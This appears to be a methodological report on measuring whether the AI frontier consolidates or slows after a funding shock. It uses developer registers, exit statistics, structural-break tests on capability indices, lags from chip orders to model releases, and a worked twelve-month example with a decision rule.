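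None of these developers was near the frontier in October 2026, according to FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service. Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable had released no models, papers or products, and AMI Labs had released no public model. Reflection had released one open-weight model, which was far behind the leaders. Thinking Machines' two best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58. Its best model was therefore about 32 points behind the leader, far outside the five-point band.

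Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Ineffable's $1.1 billion would last only about ten days. A newcomer with a cheaper method might need much less, but nobody can check that until it releases a model.

The register should therefore record the dates of each entrant's first large funding round, first base model of its own and first score near the frontier. Only the last date marks entry by capability, and a waiting rule may delay the change in the count by another quarter. xAI shows how long the process can take. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and two years later it was only about a month behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

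Funding announcements can also leave out entrants. Xiaomi, best known for phones, had a model that scored 46 in October, 20 points above Thinking Machines' best model. A company like this can pay for training with money from its other business, so an observer should look for new names in score tables as well as financial news.

FutureSearch also forecasts when the newcomers will reach the frontier. Its median date for Reflection is October 2031, with a one in ten chance that it gets there by June 2028. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight because the field changes so quickly. But FutureSearch also identifies a risk that a larger company will buy Reflection before then, which matters for the register. Such a sale would remove a possible future competitor without lowering the current count, so it should be recorded as a change of zero, with a note.

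### How many exits are unusual

A shock should cause more exits than usual, but exits are so rare that chance alone can produce a bad year. If they happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k exits in a year:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

At a rate of one exit a year, the probabilities of none, one and two exits are 36.8%, 36.8% and 18.4%. The chance of three or more is 8%, and the chance of four or more is about 2%.

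| Average exits a year | Two or more | Three or more | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 59% | 32% | 14% |
| 3 | 80% | 58% | 35% |

If one exit a year is normal, three in a year would therefore be weak evidence of a shock, and four would be fairly strong evidence. Even if the rate never changes, there is a 57% chance that at least one year in a ten-year period will have three or more exits. Waiting for three exits before inferring a shock can also miss a real one. If a funding freeze raised the rate from one exit a year to three, there would be a 42% chance of two or fewer in the first year.

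The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the normal rate of exits. The register has one clear exit in about three years, which suggests a third of an exit a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one exit a century to nearly two a year. Even two exits in a year would be extraordinary if the true rate were near the bottom of that range, while at the top, three or more would happen in more than a quarter of years.

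The result also depends on which deals are coded as exits. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made their licence-and-hire deals within five months of each other in 2024. An observer who coded all three as exits would have calculated an 8% probability for that year and might have reported that the frontier was consolidating. Only Inflection, the developer in Microsoft's deal, was at the frontier, so the deals account for one exit, which is ordinary for a year.

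The three deals also give reason to doubt that exits are independent, because companies copy each other's deals and respond to the same costs. If exits cluster, years with several of them will be more common than the formula predicts. The small number of developers has the opposite effect. If there are only five and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the average is still one exit a year, but the chance of three or more falls to about 6%.

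### Deals that escape merger filings

Official merger records are an incomplete source for the register. In the United States, companies generally have to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people is not a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence ordinarily doesn't count as one either, because the seller keeps the right to use the technology and license it to others. A deal that combines the two can therefore transfer most of a developer's capability without a filing.

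Britain can review such deals, but its record of Inflection's case came late. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* page dates the start of the inquiry to 16 July 2024, almost four months after Microsoft's announcement. The CMA also needed a legal basis for the review, which it found in the companies' combined share of UK chatbot visits. That share was above 25%, but Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. Most of it came from Microsoft's side, which for this purpose included OpenAI's ChatGPT. If a company with few chatbot users had hired the same team, the deal might have escaped review, even though Inflection would still have left the frontier.

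Merger law also uses a standard of control that doesn't suit a count. The UK recognises three levels of control, according to the law firm Weil, and the lowest is "material influence" over a company's commercial policy. In the Inflection case, the CMA considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it this level of influence over OpenAI. A count that merged developers on that basis would have treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one group, although OpenAI ran its own training. In March 2025, the CMA decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page. The register should note such ties but keep the developers separate unless one can direct the other's training.

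The best way to find unfiled deals is to track where founders and research leaders move. If several leave one company for the same rival in one month, an observer should look for a licence agreement between the two companies.

### Quiet abandonments

A developer can also give up frontier training without any deal. It has little reason to announce this, since the news could alarm investors and customers. If it keeps selling a product built on another company's model, its users may not notice. The score rule will remove it from the count after two quarters outside the band, but the register still needs to include the reason for the exit and an approximate date.

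Job postings can give an early sign that a developer is leaving the frontier. A developer planning another large training run usually needs engineers for pre-training and for its chip clusters, so a long absence of such vacancies may mean it has no such plans. Epoch AI archives postings daily, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI. An archive is most useful for developers in a weaker position, and someone has to start it before a shock, because companies take old postings down. China's developers deserve particular attention because they have less money for large training runs. Epoch AI found that the country's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

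Long gaps between releases are easy to spot but are often misleading signs of exit, because a developer can come back after one, as Meta and Google did in 2026. It helps to check what the next release is built on. If a developer that used to pre-train its own models releases one built on another developer's weights, it may have stopped training base models.

Chip leases are harder to hide because they involve large sums, but a lease doesn't prove that a developer has left. In mid-2026 SpaceX showed several signs of an exit. It rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May and agreed in June to rent Google about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reported that xAI's pre-training team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five within a year, and that eight of its co-founders had left.

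SpaceX had a more ordinary reason for the lease. It had struggled to link Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Colossus 1 also held several generations of chips, and in a large training run the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. SpaceX kept its newer, more uniform data centres for its own models, according to ifeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), and its finance chief said it had not abandoned Grok. In August a new Grok model came within two points of the leader, so an observer who had recorded an exit in June would have had to reverse it.

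Such signs should therefore open a provisional row, which becomes an exit only when the company confirms it or stronger evidence arrives. SpaceXAI's row is still provisional. In November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that SpaceX was making more than half its money from these rentals while Musk sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. SpaceX also held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. The row should change to an exit if SpaceX moves Grok to another company's base model, or if it rents out most of Colossus 2 and trains no new base model elsewhere.

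## Measuring the pace of the frontier

A register can show that a developer has left the frontier, but not whether the frontier has slowed. Detecting a slowdown requires a test that can distinguish a real change of pace from noise in the best scores.

### Why only record-setting models count

The average score of new models can move quite differently from the frontier. Epoch AI's ECI scores, as of 1 September 2026, include 13 models released in April and 12 released in July. The average rose from 150.2 in April to 154.7 in July, a rate of about 18 points a year. The best score rose only from 161.7 to 162.5, or about 3 points a year. Weaker models were catching up while the frontier barely moved, which a series of averages would not show.

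The pace of the frontier is the slope of a straight line fitted to scores over time, using only models that scored higher than every earlier model. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI kept the 17 that met this criterion.

Frequent releases can make this pace look faster than it is, because gains reach the public in small steps rather than in occasional big launches. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by drawing straight lines between successive records to get a value for every day. Its broad conclusions were the same with and without this adjustment.

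### Two tests for a break

A piecewise-linear fit is a line that can change slope once:

best score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the date of the bend. The pace is b before the bend and b + c after it, so c is negative if the pace slows. For each possible date, a computer finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, then keeps the date whose line has the smallest sum.

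Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for a change in the ECI's pace, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The pace rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters and on which lower values are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. The BIC difference amounts to odds of about six to one in favour of a bend, if both lines seemed equally likely beforehand.

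The date of the speed-up is much less certain than the speed-up itself. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, while the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. If the date of a later slowdown were that uncertain, the date alone would not be enough to link the slowdown to a particular shock.

A Chow test allows for a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. It compares one line through all the records with two separate lines, one on each side of a chosen date:

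F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and n is the number of records. F is large when splitting the data removes a lot of error.

Thirteen reasoning models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between September 2024 and June 2026. A line fitted to the records through October 2025 rises 12.7 points a year, and one fitted to the later records rises 17.4. The pace seems to have risen by more than a third, but the change is not statistically significant. The sum of squared residuals is 14.7 for a single line through all the records and 10.5 for the two separate lines, which gives a Chow test F statistic of 1.8. With 13 records, F would have to exceed about 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level.

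If the break date is unknown, an analyst can run the test at many dates and take the largest F. Testing many dates makes a large F more likely by chance, so the threshold for significance has to be higher. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) searches for a break in this way, using a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments. One of its measures compares the computing time a model and a human expert need to reach the same result. The model's advantage on this measure doubled every 14 months until a break on 11 December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since. A second measure from the same runs, the quality of the final result, had no significant break, so an analyst who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported either finding.

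After a shock, the observer doesn't need to search for the date because it is known. Before new scores arrive, the observer should choose the measure and the date to test, allowing for the time a shock takes to affect releases.

### The acceleration of 2024

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, also began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased by 40% that October. *METR Time Horizons* reports a larger change, from doubling every 7 months to doubling about every 3.5 months, or from about threefold growth a year to about tenfold.

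In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted scores not used to fit it. The ECI, the time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed none. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a break. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The acceleration may have been weaker in other kinds of work.

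Across those three measures, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. This implies a jump as well as a steeper slope. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, and the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points higher in September 2024. A single unbroken line can only approximate a jump by bending before it, which may be why the best-fitting date for the bend was five months before the first reasoning models came out.

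If a jump of 4.7 points falls in the year before a shock, using that year as the baseline puts the pace at almost 19 points instead of 14. A return to 14 would then look like a slowdown of about 25%, even though the underlying trend had not changed.

A similar problem arose in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI. That was about six points above the September trend line and at the upper edge of its 90% range. A refit of the index may explain part of the excess, but the rise is also large within a single version of the index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that compares several models, lists 153 for Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in November 2025, and 173 for the best model in late 2026, a rise of about 20 points in roughly a year.

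We need more records to tell whether the latest year's pace was another jump or the start of a steeper trend. Until then, a slowdown could reasonably be measured against either the longer trend or the latest year. For example, if a shock came in early 2027 and the pace afterwards was 14 points a year, that pace would match the longer trend but be 30% slower than the latest year's.

### How soon a slowdown would show

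Suppose the pace halves from 15 points a year to 7.5. The frontier then falls behind its old trend by 0.625 points a month. The time until the shortfall exceeds the uncertainty on one model's score is:

months = 12 × uncertainty in points / (old pace − new pace)

The uncertainty in a model's score can be larger in one direction than the other. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the score could be about 2.5 points too high or 4.4 points too low.

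| Fall in pace, from 15 points a year | Shortfall added each month | Months to exceed 2.4 points | Months to exceed 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a quarter | 0.31 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| By half | 0.63 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| By three quarters | 0.94 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| To zero | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

If the pace of the frontier halved, the change would therefore take about four to seven months to detect. Seven is the safer figure, because an observer who sees a low score has to rule out the possibility that the score understates the model's ability and the model is still on the old trend. A 25% slowdown could go unnoticed for more than a year.

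The interval around a model's score can narrow as the model takes more tests. By September 2026, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro was only 2.0 points above its score. If the pace of the frontier halved, scores would fall that far short of the previous trend in about three months. But the newest models matter most after a shock, and their scores are less certain. Claude Fable 5's interval extended 3.3 points above its score, a shortfall that would take about five months to develop at half the previous pace.

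Epoch AI's September trend, with its 90% range for the next record, leads to a similar result. If the pace had halved immediately after Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, a model exactly on the slower trend would have fallen below that range about six months later, in mid-December.

An acceleration should be easier to detect. Ho and colleagues simulated one by generating artificial benchmark scores in which the models' pace suddenly increased, then fitting a piecewise line as each month's data arrived. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace had not changed.

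The method can also miss real changes. On actual data, it estimated the 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so they would have recorded no acceleration if they had applied the threshold strictly.

They did not simulate a slowdown, which is harder to detect, partly because halving the pace produces a smaller change than doubling it. If the pace is 15 points a year, doubling it moves the frontier away from its old trend by 1.25 points a month, while halving it moves the frontier away by about 0.6. If noise stays the same, detecting a halving would therefore take roughly four to six months instead of two to three.

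A slowdown also produces fewer records. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record came every 53 days on average and added about 2.2 points. If the pace halved and each record still added that much, records would come every 106 days. Six months after the change, an observer would have one or two new records, too few to estimate a slope. GPT-4's year at the top was an extreme case, since for most of it there were no new records to fit.

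A long gap between records is some evidence of a slowdown, but it is easy to misread. The trend line passes through models on the day they come out, so the best score always falls below it before the next record. On 1 September 2026, Fable 5's score of 162.5 had been the record for 12 weeks and was nearly three points below trend. Two more weeks without a new record would have put it below Epoch AI's 90% range. Declaring a slowdown then would have been wrong, because the frontier was above trend by November. It is safer to compare new records with the trend on their release dates, and to treat a long wait as a reason to look at other evidence.

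Curves that level off can be equally misleading. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The paper presented the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a forecast.

Such a curve is steepest at half its maximum height, so a steepest point in mid-2025, when leading models had time horizons of about 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. The last model in their data came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed five days later with a time horizon of 289 minutes, according to the METR results in Epoch AI's data. Its interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out a plateau. But it shows that a good fit to past data is weak evidence about whether progress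 is about to level off.

### Measures behind the scores

Scores respond slowly, so it helps to track what developers put into their models. The largest training runs are the most direct input, but developers now disclose too little about them for anyone to detect a recent slowdown.

Chip sales are easier to follow. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A funding freeze could show up in this data within a quarter or two, as buyers cancel or postpone orders.

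Chip sales are still a poor substitute for capability scores. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but their growth then slowed sharply just as the ECI frontier sped up. Better training methods and a larger share of chips for research can both raise capability while sales growth falls. A drop in sales may therefore mean that developers will run short of computing power later, but it doesn't show that the frontier has already slowed.

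Pretraining loss is a closer measure of capability. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as training grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

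This is evidence from outside benchmarks that the pace rose in 2026. But it covers one company and one kind of text, and OpenAI decides whether to publish more. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress on the ECI, which rose by about 20 points in the latest year instead of 14 or 15. Post-training and extra computation during use can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

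### From funding to release

A loss of funding affects several stages of development before it shows up on a leaderboard. Developers first order fewer chips, but earlier orders keep arriving. Training runs then grow more slowly or start later. The resulting models still go through post-training and safety testing before release, and benchmark results come after that.

The delay depends on what the money was for. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a funding freeze begins in January 2027. Chips already on order keep arriving for nine months, a model takes six months from the start of training to release, and the pace of the frontier then halves. The last row uses the seven months it takes for the effect of that halving to exceed the uncertainty on a score.

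| | Freeze stops orders for new chips | Freeze stops developers renting existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Funding stops | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Training runs are affected | October 2027 | January 2027 |
| First affected models come out | April 2028 | July 2027 |
| Slowdown exceeds the uncertainty | November 2028 | February 2028 |

In the first case, scores can't confirm the slowdown for almost two years, although chip sales could have shown early signs of it in the first half of 2027. In the second case, chip sales might not change, because other customers could rent the same hardware. The early signs would instead be broken leases and postponed training runs.

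A small delay may never show in the scores. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points, less than the uncertainty in either direction on Gemini 3 Pro's score. A rival could also set a record in the meantime. Anthropic chose this delay, but a six-week delay at one developer caused by a shock, such as a funding problem, would be just as hard to see.

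### When the tests change

Revising the tests can change the measured pace of progress even when the AI systems stay the same. METR revised its set of tasks between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time horizons, and Costa compared the results of seven systems measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones, so a doubling every 7 months on the old version would become one every 5.8 months on the new version.

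Joining the two versions without correcting for this could hide a real slowdown of up to 17% at the join. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which puts that limit anywhere from 2% to 28%. Seven systems are too few for a precise correction. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% change in slope. Testers should therefore run a broad set of old models, including weak ones, on each new version before they retire the old version.

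Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index was a more obvious break because it re-scored only the newest models. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, had to switch to the ECI as a result.

The ECI avoids this kind of break by fitting all its scores together, but old scores then change when the index is refitted. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's data to December 2025 and 153.3 in the data of September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists it at 155, a rise of three points for an unchanged model. If the frontier advanced at half its usual pace, it would take almost five months to fall that far below the trend. Comparing a new model's score with an old trend line could therefore make a refit look like a change of pace, or hide a real slowdown.

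Epoch AI warns that the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no absolute meaning, though a relative change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. The old and new pace should therefore come from the same fit. It is better to report that "the pace fell by half" than that "the pace fell by seven points a year", because the first doesn't depend on the size of the index's units.

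The mix of tasks in an index affects its results even when no one revises the mix. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's own capability index differed from the ECI because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while mathematics drives more of the ECI's recent gains. If a shock led developers to cut mathematics research but protect their coding products, one index could show a slowdown while the other did not.

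### Models that outsiders can't test

Released models can be less capable than the ones developers use internally. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. Safeguards can also distort a released model's score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score partly reflected Opus 4.8's ability.

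A constant delay before release does not affect the measured pace of the frontier. If every model comes out three months after it is ready, the trend line shifts by three months but keeps the same slope. A change in the delay distorts the measurement. Suppose the delay grows from two months to five over a year in which internal models improve at a steady rate, gaining 15 points. The released frontier advances by only nine months' worth of progress, or about 11 points, so its pace is a quarter lower even though internal progress has not slowed.

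When developers hold models back, that counts as a slowdown here, because the frontier includes only released models. The released frontier could catch up in a day if developers stopped holding models back, whereas a shortage of chips would take much longer to undo. An observer should therefore record when a developer announces or first uses a model, as well as when the public gets it. If the time between those dates grows after a shock, at least part of the slowdown is in releases rather than research.

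## Reading the indicators together after a shock

After a shock, the pace of the frontier shows whether there has been a slowdown. Exits and the moving-threshold count show whether there has been a consolidation, and the gap between developers helps when those two conflict. A fixed-threshold count is little help because it can rise in every case.

### Expected readings in the four cases

The table shows how six indicators should move in each case. "Survivors" are developers that were at the frontier before the shock and still train models there under their own control. The gap is the difference between the best scores of the leading and fifth-ranked developers.

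| Indicator | Neither | Consolidation only | Slowdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-threshold count | Rises, because compute gets cheaper | Rises, because newcomers arrive and developers that leave stay on the list | Rises, perhaps more slowly, because smaller developers still reach the threshold | Rises, perhaps more slowly, because some newcomers still arrive and nobody comes off the list |
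| Moving-threshold count | Steady, because the threshold grows with the largest run | Falls, because some developers stop training | Steady or rising, because followers catch up with the leader | Falls, but by less than the number of exits if followers fill some of the places |
| Gap from first to fifth | Steady, because developers advance at similar rates | Widens, because a weaker developer moves up to fifth | Narrows, because followers can copy a leader that has slowed | Uncertain, because exits widen it and catching up narrows it |
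| Exit rate | Normal, because every developer can still pay its bills | Rises, because weaker developers sell or close | Normal, because developers can afford to wait | Rises, because some developers run out of money while they wait |
| Pace of the frontier | On trend, because the largest runs go ahead | On trend, because the survivors' runs go ahead | Below trend, because developers postpone their largest runs | Below trend, because the survivors postpone theirs |
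| Compute used by survivors | Grows as before, because orders continue | Grows faster, because survivors take over chips | Grows more slowly, because developers cancel orders | Grows more slowly, though chips from departed developers soften the fall |

The last two rows are linked. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how compute affects METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments. If both kinds of compute grow together, the result is a simple proportion:

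growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research and development compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. A 5-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corresponds roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the ECI frontier should also advance half as fast.

The proportion holds only if extra compute has the same effect at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share training methods. A single slope fitted both families reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. The model also assumes that research is limited by compute, not people. If researchers matter too, a shock that cuts chips but not staff would slow progress less than the model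 predicts.

### How a slowdown can raise the count

The count above a fixed compute threshold can rise even during a severe slowdown, because smaller developers keep reaching levels that the leaders passed long before. This happens in Epoch AI's plateau scenario.

A slowdown can also raise the number of developers near the frontier. Followers can use methods the leader has already shown to work, and they can train on its outputs. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 ECI points behind the frontier on average. If the leader had stopped improving while they kept gaining 15 points a year, they would have caught up in a little over six months.

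Followers can close in quickly, as they did in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by 1 September. In Epoch AI's data, the gap between the first and fifth developers fell from 9.9 points to 6.1 during those twelve weeks. The number of developers within 7.5 points of the leader rose from two to eight, as Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot moved into range. This was only a pause between records, but a longer stall would also narrow the gap and raise the count.

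### A twelve-month example

Suppose a shock hits on 1 January 2027, when six developers, A to F, are within 7.5 points of each other and the frontier is rising by 15 points a year. Three smaller developers, G, H and I, are further behind. These numbers are invented, but the 6-point gap between first and fifth is close to the real gap in September 2026.

| Developer | Best score | Largest training run, 10^26 FLOP | Chips in use, million H100 equivalents |
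|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170.0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| B | 168.5 | 16 | 3.0 |
| C | 167.0 | 12 | 2.5 |
| D | 165.5 | 8 | 2.0 |
| E | 164.0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| F | 162.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| G | 160.0 | 1.6 | Not tracked |
| H | 155.0 | 0.6 | Not tracked |
| I | 152.0 | 0.4 | Not tracked |

Seven developers have passed the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Six have passed the moving threshold, which is one tenth of the largest run, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

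The four cases work as follows:

- **Neither.** Every developer gains 15 points, and its largest run and its stock of chips both grow fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power really did quadruple in both 2024 and 2025.
- **Consolidation only.** E and F sell themselves to rivals and stop training. The survivors take over their chips and orders, and use them to serve the customers of E and F. Everything else grows as in a normal year.
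- **Slowdown only.** A to F only double their runs and their chips, and A gains 7.5 points. Smaller runs are easier to pay for, so G, H and I still triple theirs. Every follower closes a third of its gap to A.
- **Both.** E and F sell themselves, and the other developers grow as in the slowdown.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the pace changes on the day of the shock. These are the readings a year later:

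| Indicator | At the shock | Neither | Consolidation only | Slowdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that have ever passed 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Developers above one tenth of the largest run | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gap from first to fifth, points | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Exits during the year | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pace, points per year | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
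| Growth in compute used by survivors | 4.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 4.9-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.4-fold |

The fixed-threshold count is nine in every case, because H and I cross the threshold and E and F stay on the list. Removing E and F after a consolidation would return the count to seven, its level before the shock.

The moving count depends on whether G passes the threshold. After a normal year, A's largest run is 80 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 8 × 10^26 and G's run of 6.4 × 10^26 falls short. In the slowdown, A reaches only 40 × 10^26, so the threshold is 4 × 10^26 and G passes it with 4.8 × 10^26. If G had only doubled its run, it would have missed the threshold, and the count would have been six without exits and four with them after either a normal year or a slowdown.

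When a consolidation and a slowdown happen together, the gap hardly changes, so an observer who relied on it would conclude that nothing had happened. When E and F exit, G moves up to fifth place. That would widen the gap to 10 points, but G also catches up, which brings it back to 6.7.

Under a six-month lag rule, the slowdown would look like a consolidation. E ends the year only 4 points behind, but at 7.5 points a year that gap equals more than six months of progress, so the rule would exclude both E and F even though no developer had left.

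In the compute row, the six developers start with 14 million H100 equivalents, of which A to D have 11.5 million. In the consolidation, A to D end the year with all 56 million, or 4.9 times what they started with. If they use the acquired chips for research instead of serving customers, the proportion from Whitfill and colleagues suggests the pace would rise to about 17 points a year. In that case, the consolidation would speed up progress at the frontier, at least for a while.

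### Which indicators move first

Deals are the first indicator to change after a shock. A developer that can't raise money may sell itself or lease out its chips within weeks, and the register can record the deal the day it is announced.

Chip orders take a quarter or two to show a change, because suppliers report their sales quarterly. Chips must also be delivered and installed, and Epoch AI allows one to two quarters between sale and operation. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

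Scores change even later. The largest training runs last about 100 days, according to Epoch AI, and testing can take longer than training. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other work before it released GPT-4, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. Together, these stages take roughly six to sixteen months, from the sale of a chip to the release of a model trained on it. The pace of improvement then has to stay low for several months before the shortfall exceeds the uncertainty in the scores.

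The gap and the moving count can change at any point in this order. A follower's release can narrow the gap, and a large new run by the leader can lower the moving count.

Early readings are misleading because exits appear before a slowdown does. If a shock causes both a consolidation and a slowdown, an observer will probably see several exits and a normal pace in the first six months, which looks like a consolidation alone. The observer can't rule out a slowdown until the first models affected by the shock have come out.

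### A decision rule

An observer should record a **consolidation** if exits have exceeded entries since the shock and the moving-threshold count has been below its starting level for two quarters in a row.

An observer should record a **slowdown** if new records, on the day of their release, fall below the old trend by more than the uncertainty in a score. A cautious figure for that uncertainty is 4.4 ECI points, the larger of the two possible errors for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. If six months pass without a new record, the observer should record a slowdown if the best score is then that far below the trend. Records previously arrived every 53 days on average, and if they came at random at that rate, a six-month wait would have a probability of about 3%.

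The table applies the rule to a shock on 1 January 2027.

| Date | What to check | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| By 8 January 2027 | Save the roster, scores and compute estimates; choose the index, the trend and the groups for comparison | Nothing yet |
| First day of each month | Deals, leases and movements of senior staff | Provisional exits |
| 1 April 2027 | Chip orders, moving count and gap | An early warning |
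| 1 July 2027 | The same, plus any new records | Consolidation |
| 1 January 2028 | All six indicators | Consolidation, or a large slowdown |
| 1 January 2029 | All six indicators | Slowdown or no slowdown |
| 1 January 2030 | Pace, and the research that departed developers had been doing | Possible delayed effects |

An observer can record a slowdown as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but has to wait two years before recording "no slowdown", because a freeze on chip orders can take almost that long to show up in the scores.

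If two developers leave and the moving count stays the same, newcomers have probably taken their places. The gap between the leader and the fifth developer shows how strong those newcomers are. If that gap is about the same as before, the number of serious competitors hasn't fallen. If the fifth developer is much further behind, as G is in the example's consolidation, the observer should record a consolidation despite the steady count.

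The count can also fall without anyone leaving, if the leader trains a much larger model and raises the threshold. If the gap hasn't widened, the rivals are still competitive and there has been no consolidation. If the gap has widened and stays wide for two quarters, one of the rivals may have stopped competing without announcing it, so the observer should check job postings and chip leases before concluding that one has.

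The rule needs a way to decide when one score is really higher than another. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its method so it can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. An observer could require a probability of, for example, 90% before treating a new top score as a record.

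A slowdown is also worth checking on a second measure, because a test can run out of hard tasks. If the best models all score near the maximum, the frontier will appear to slow even if the models are still improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

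### An accelerating trend can hide a slowdown

The rule compares the pace after a shock with the pace before it. Suppose the pace would have risen from 15 points a year to 22.5 without the shock, and the shock cuts that higher pace by a third. The frontier then keeps rising by 15 points a year, and the rule detects no slowdown.

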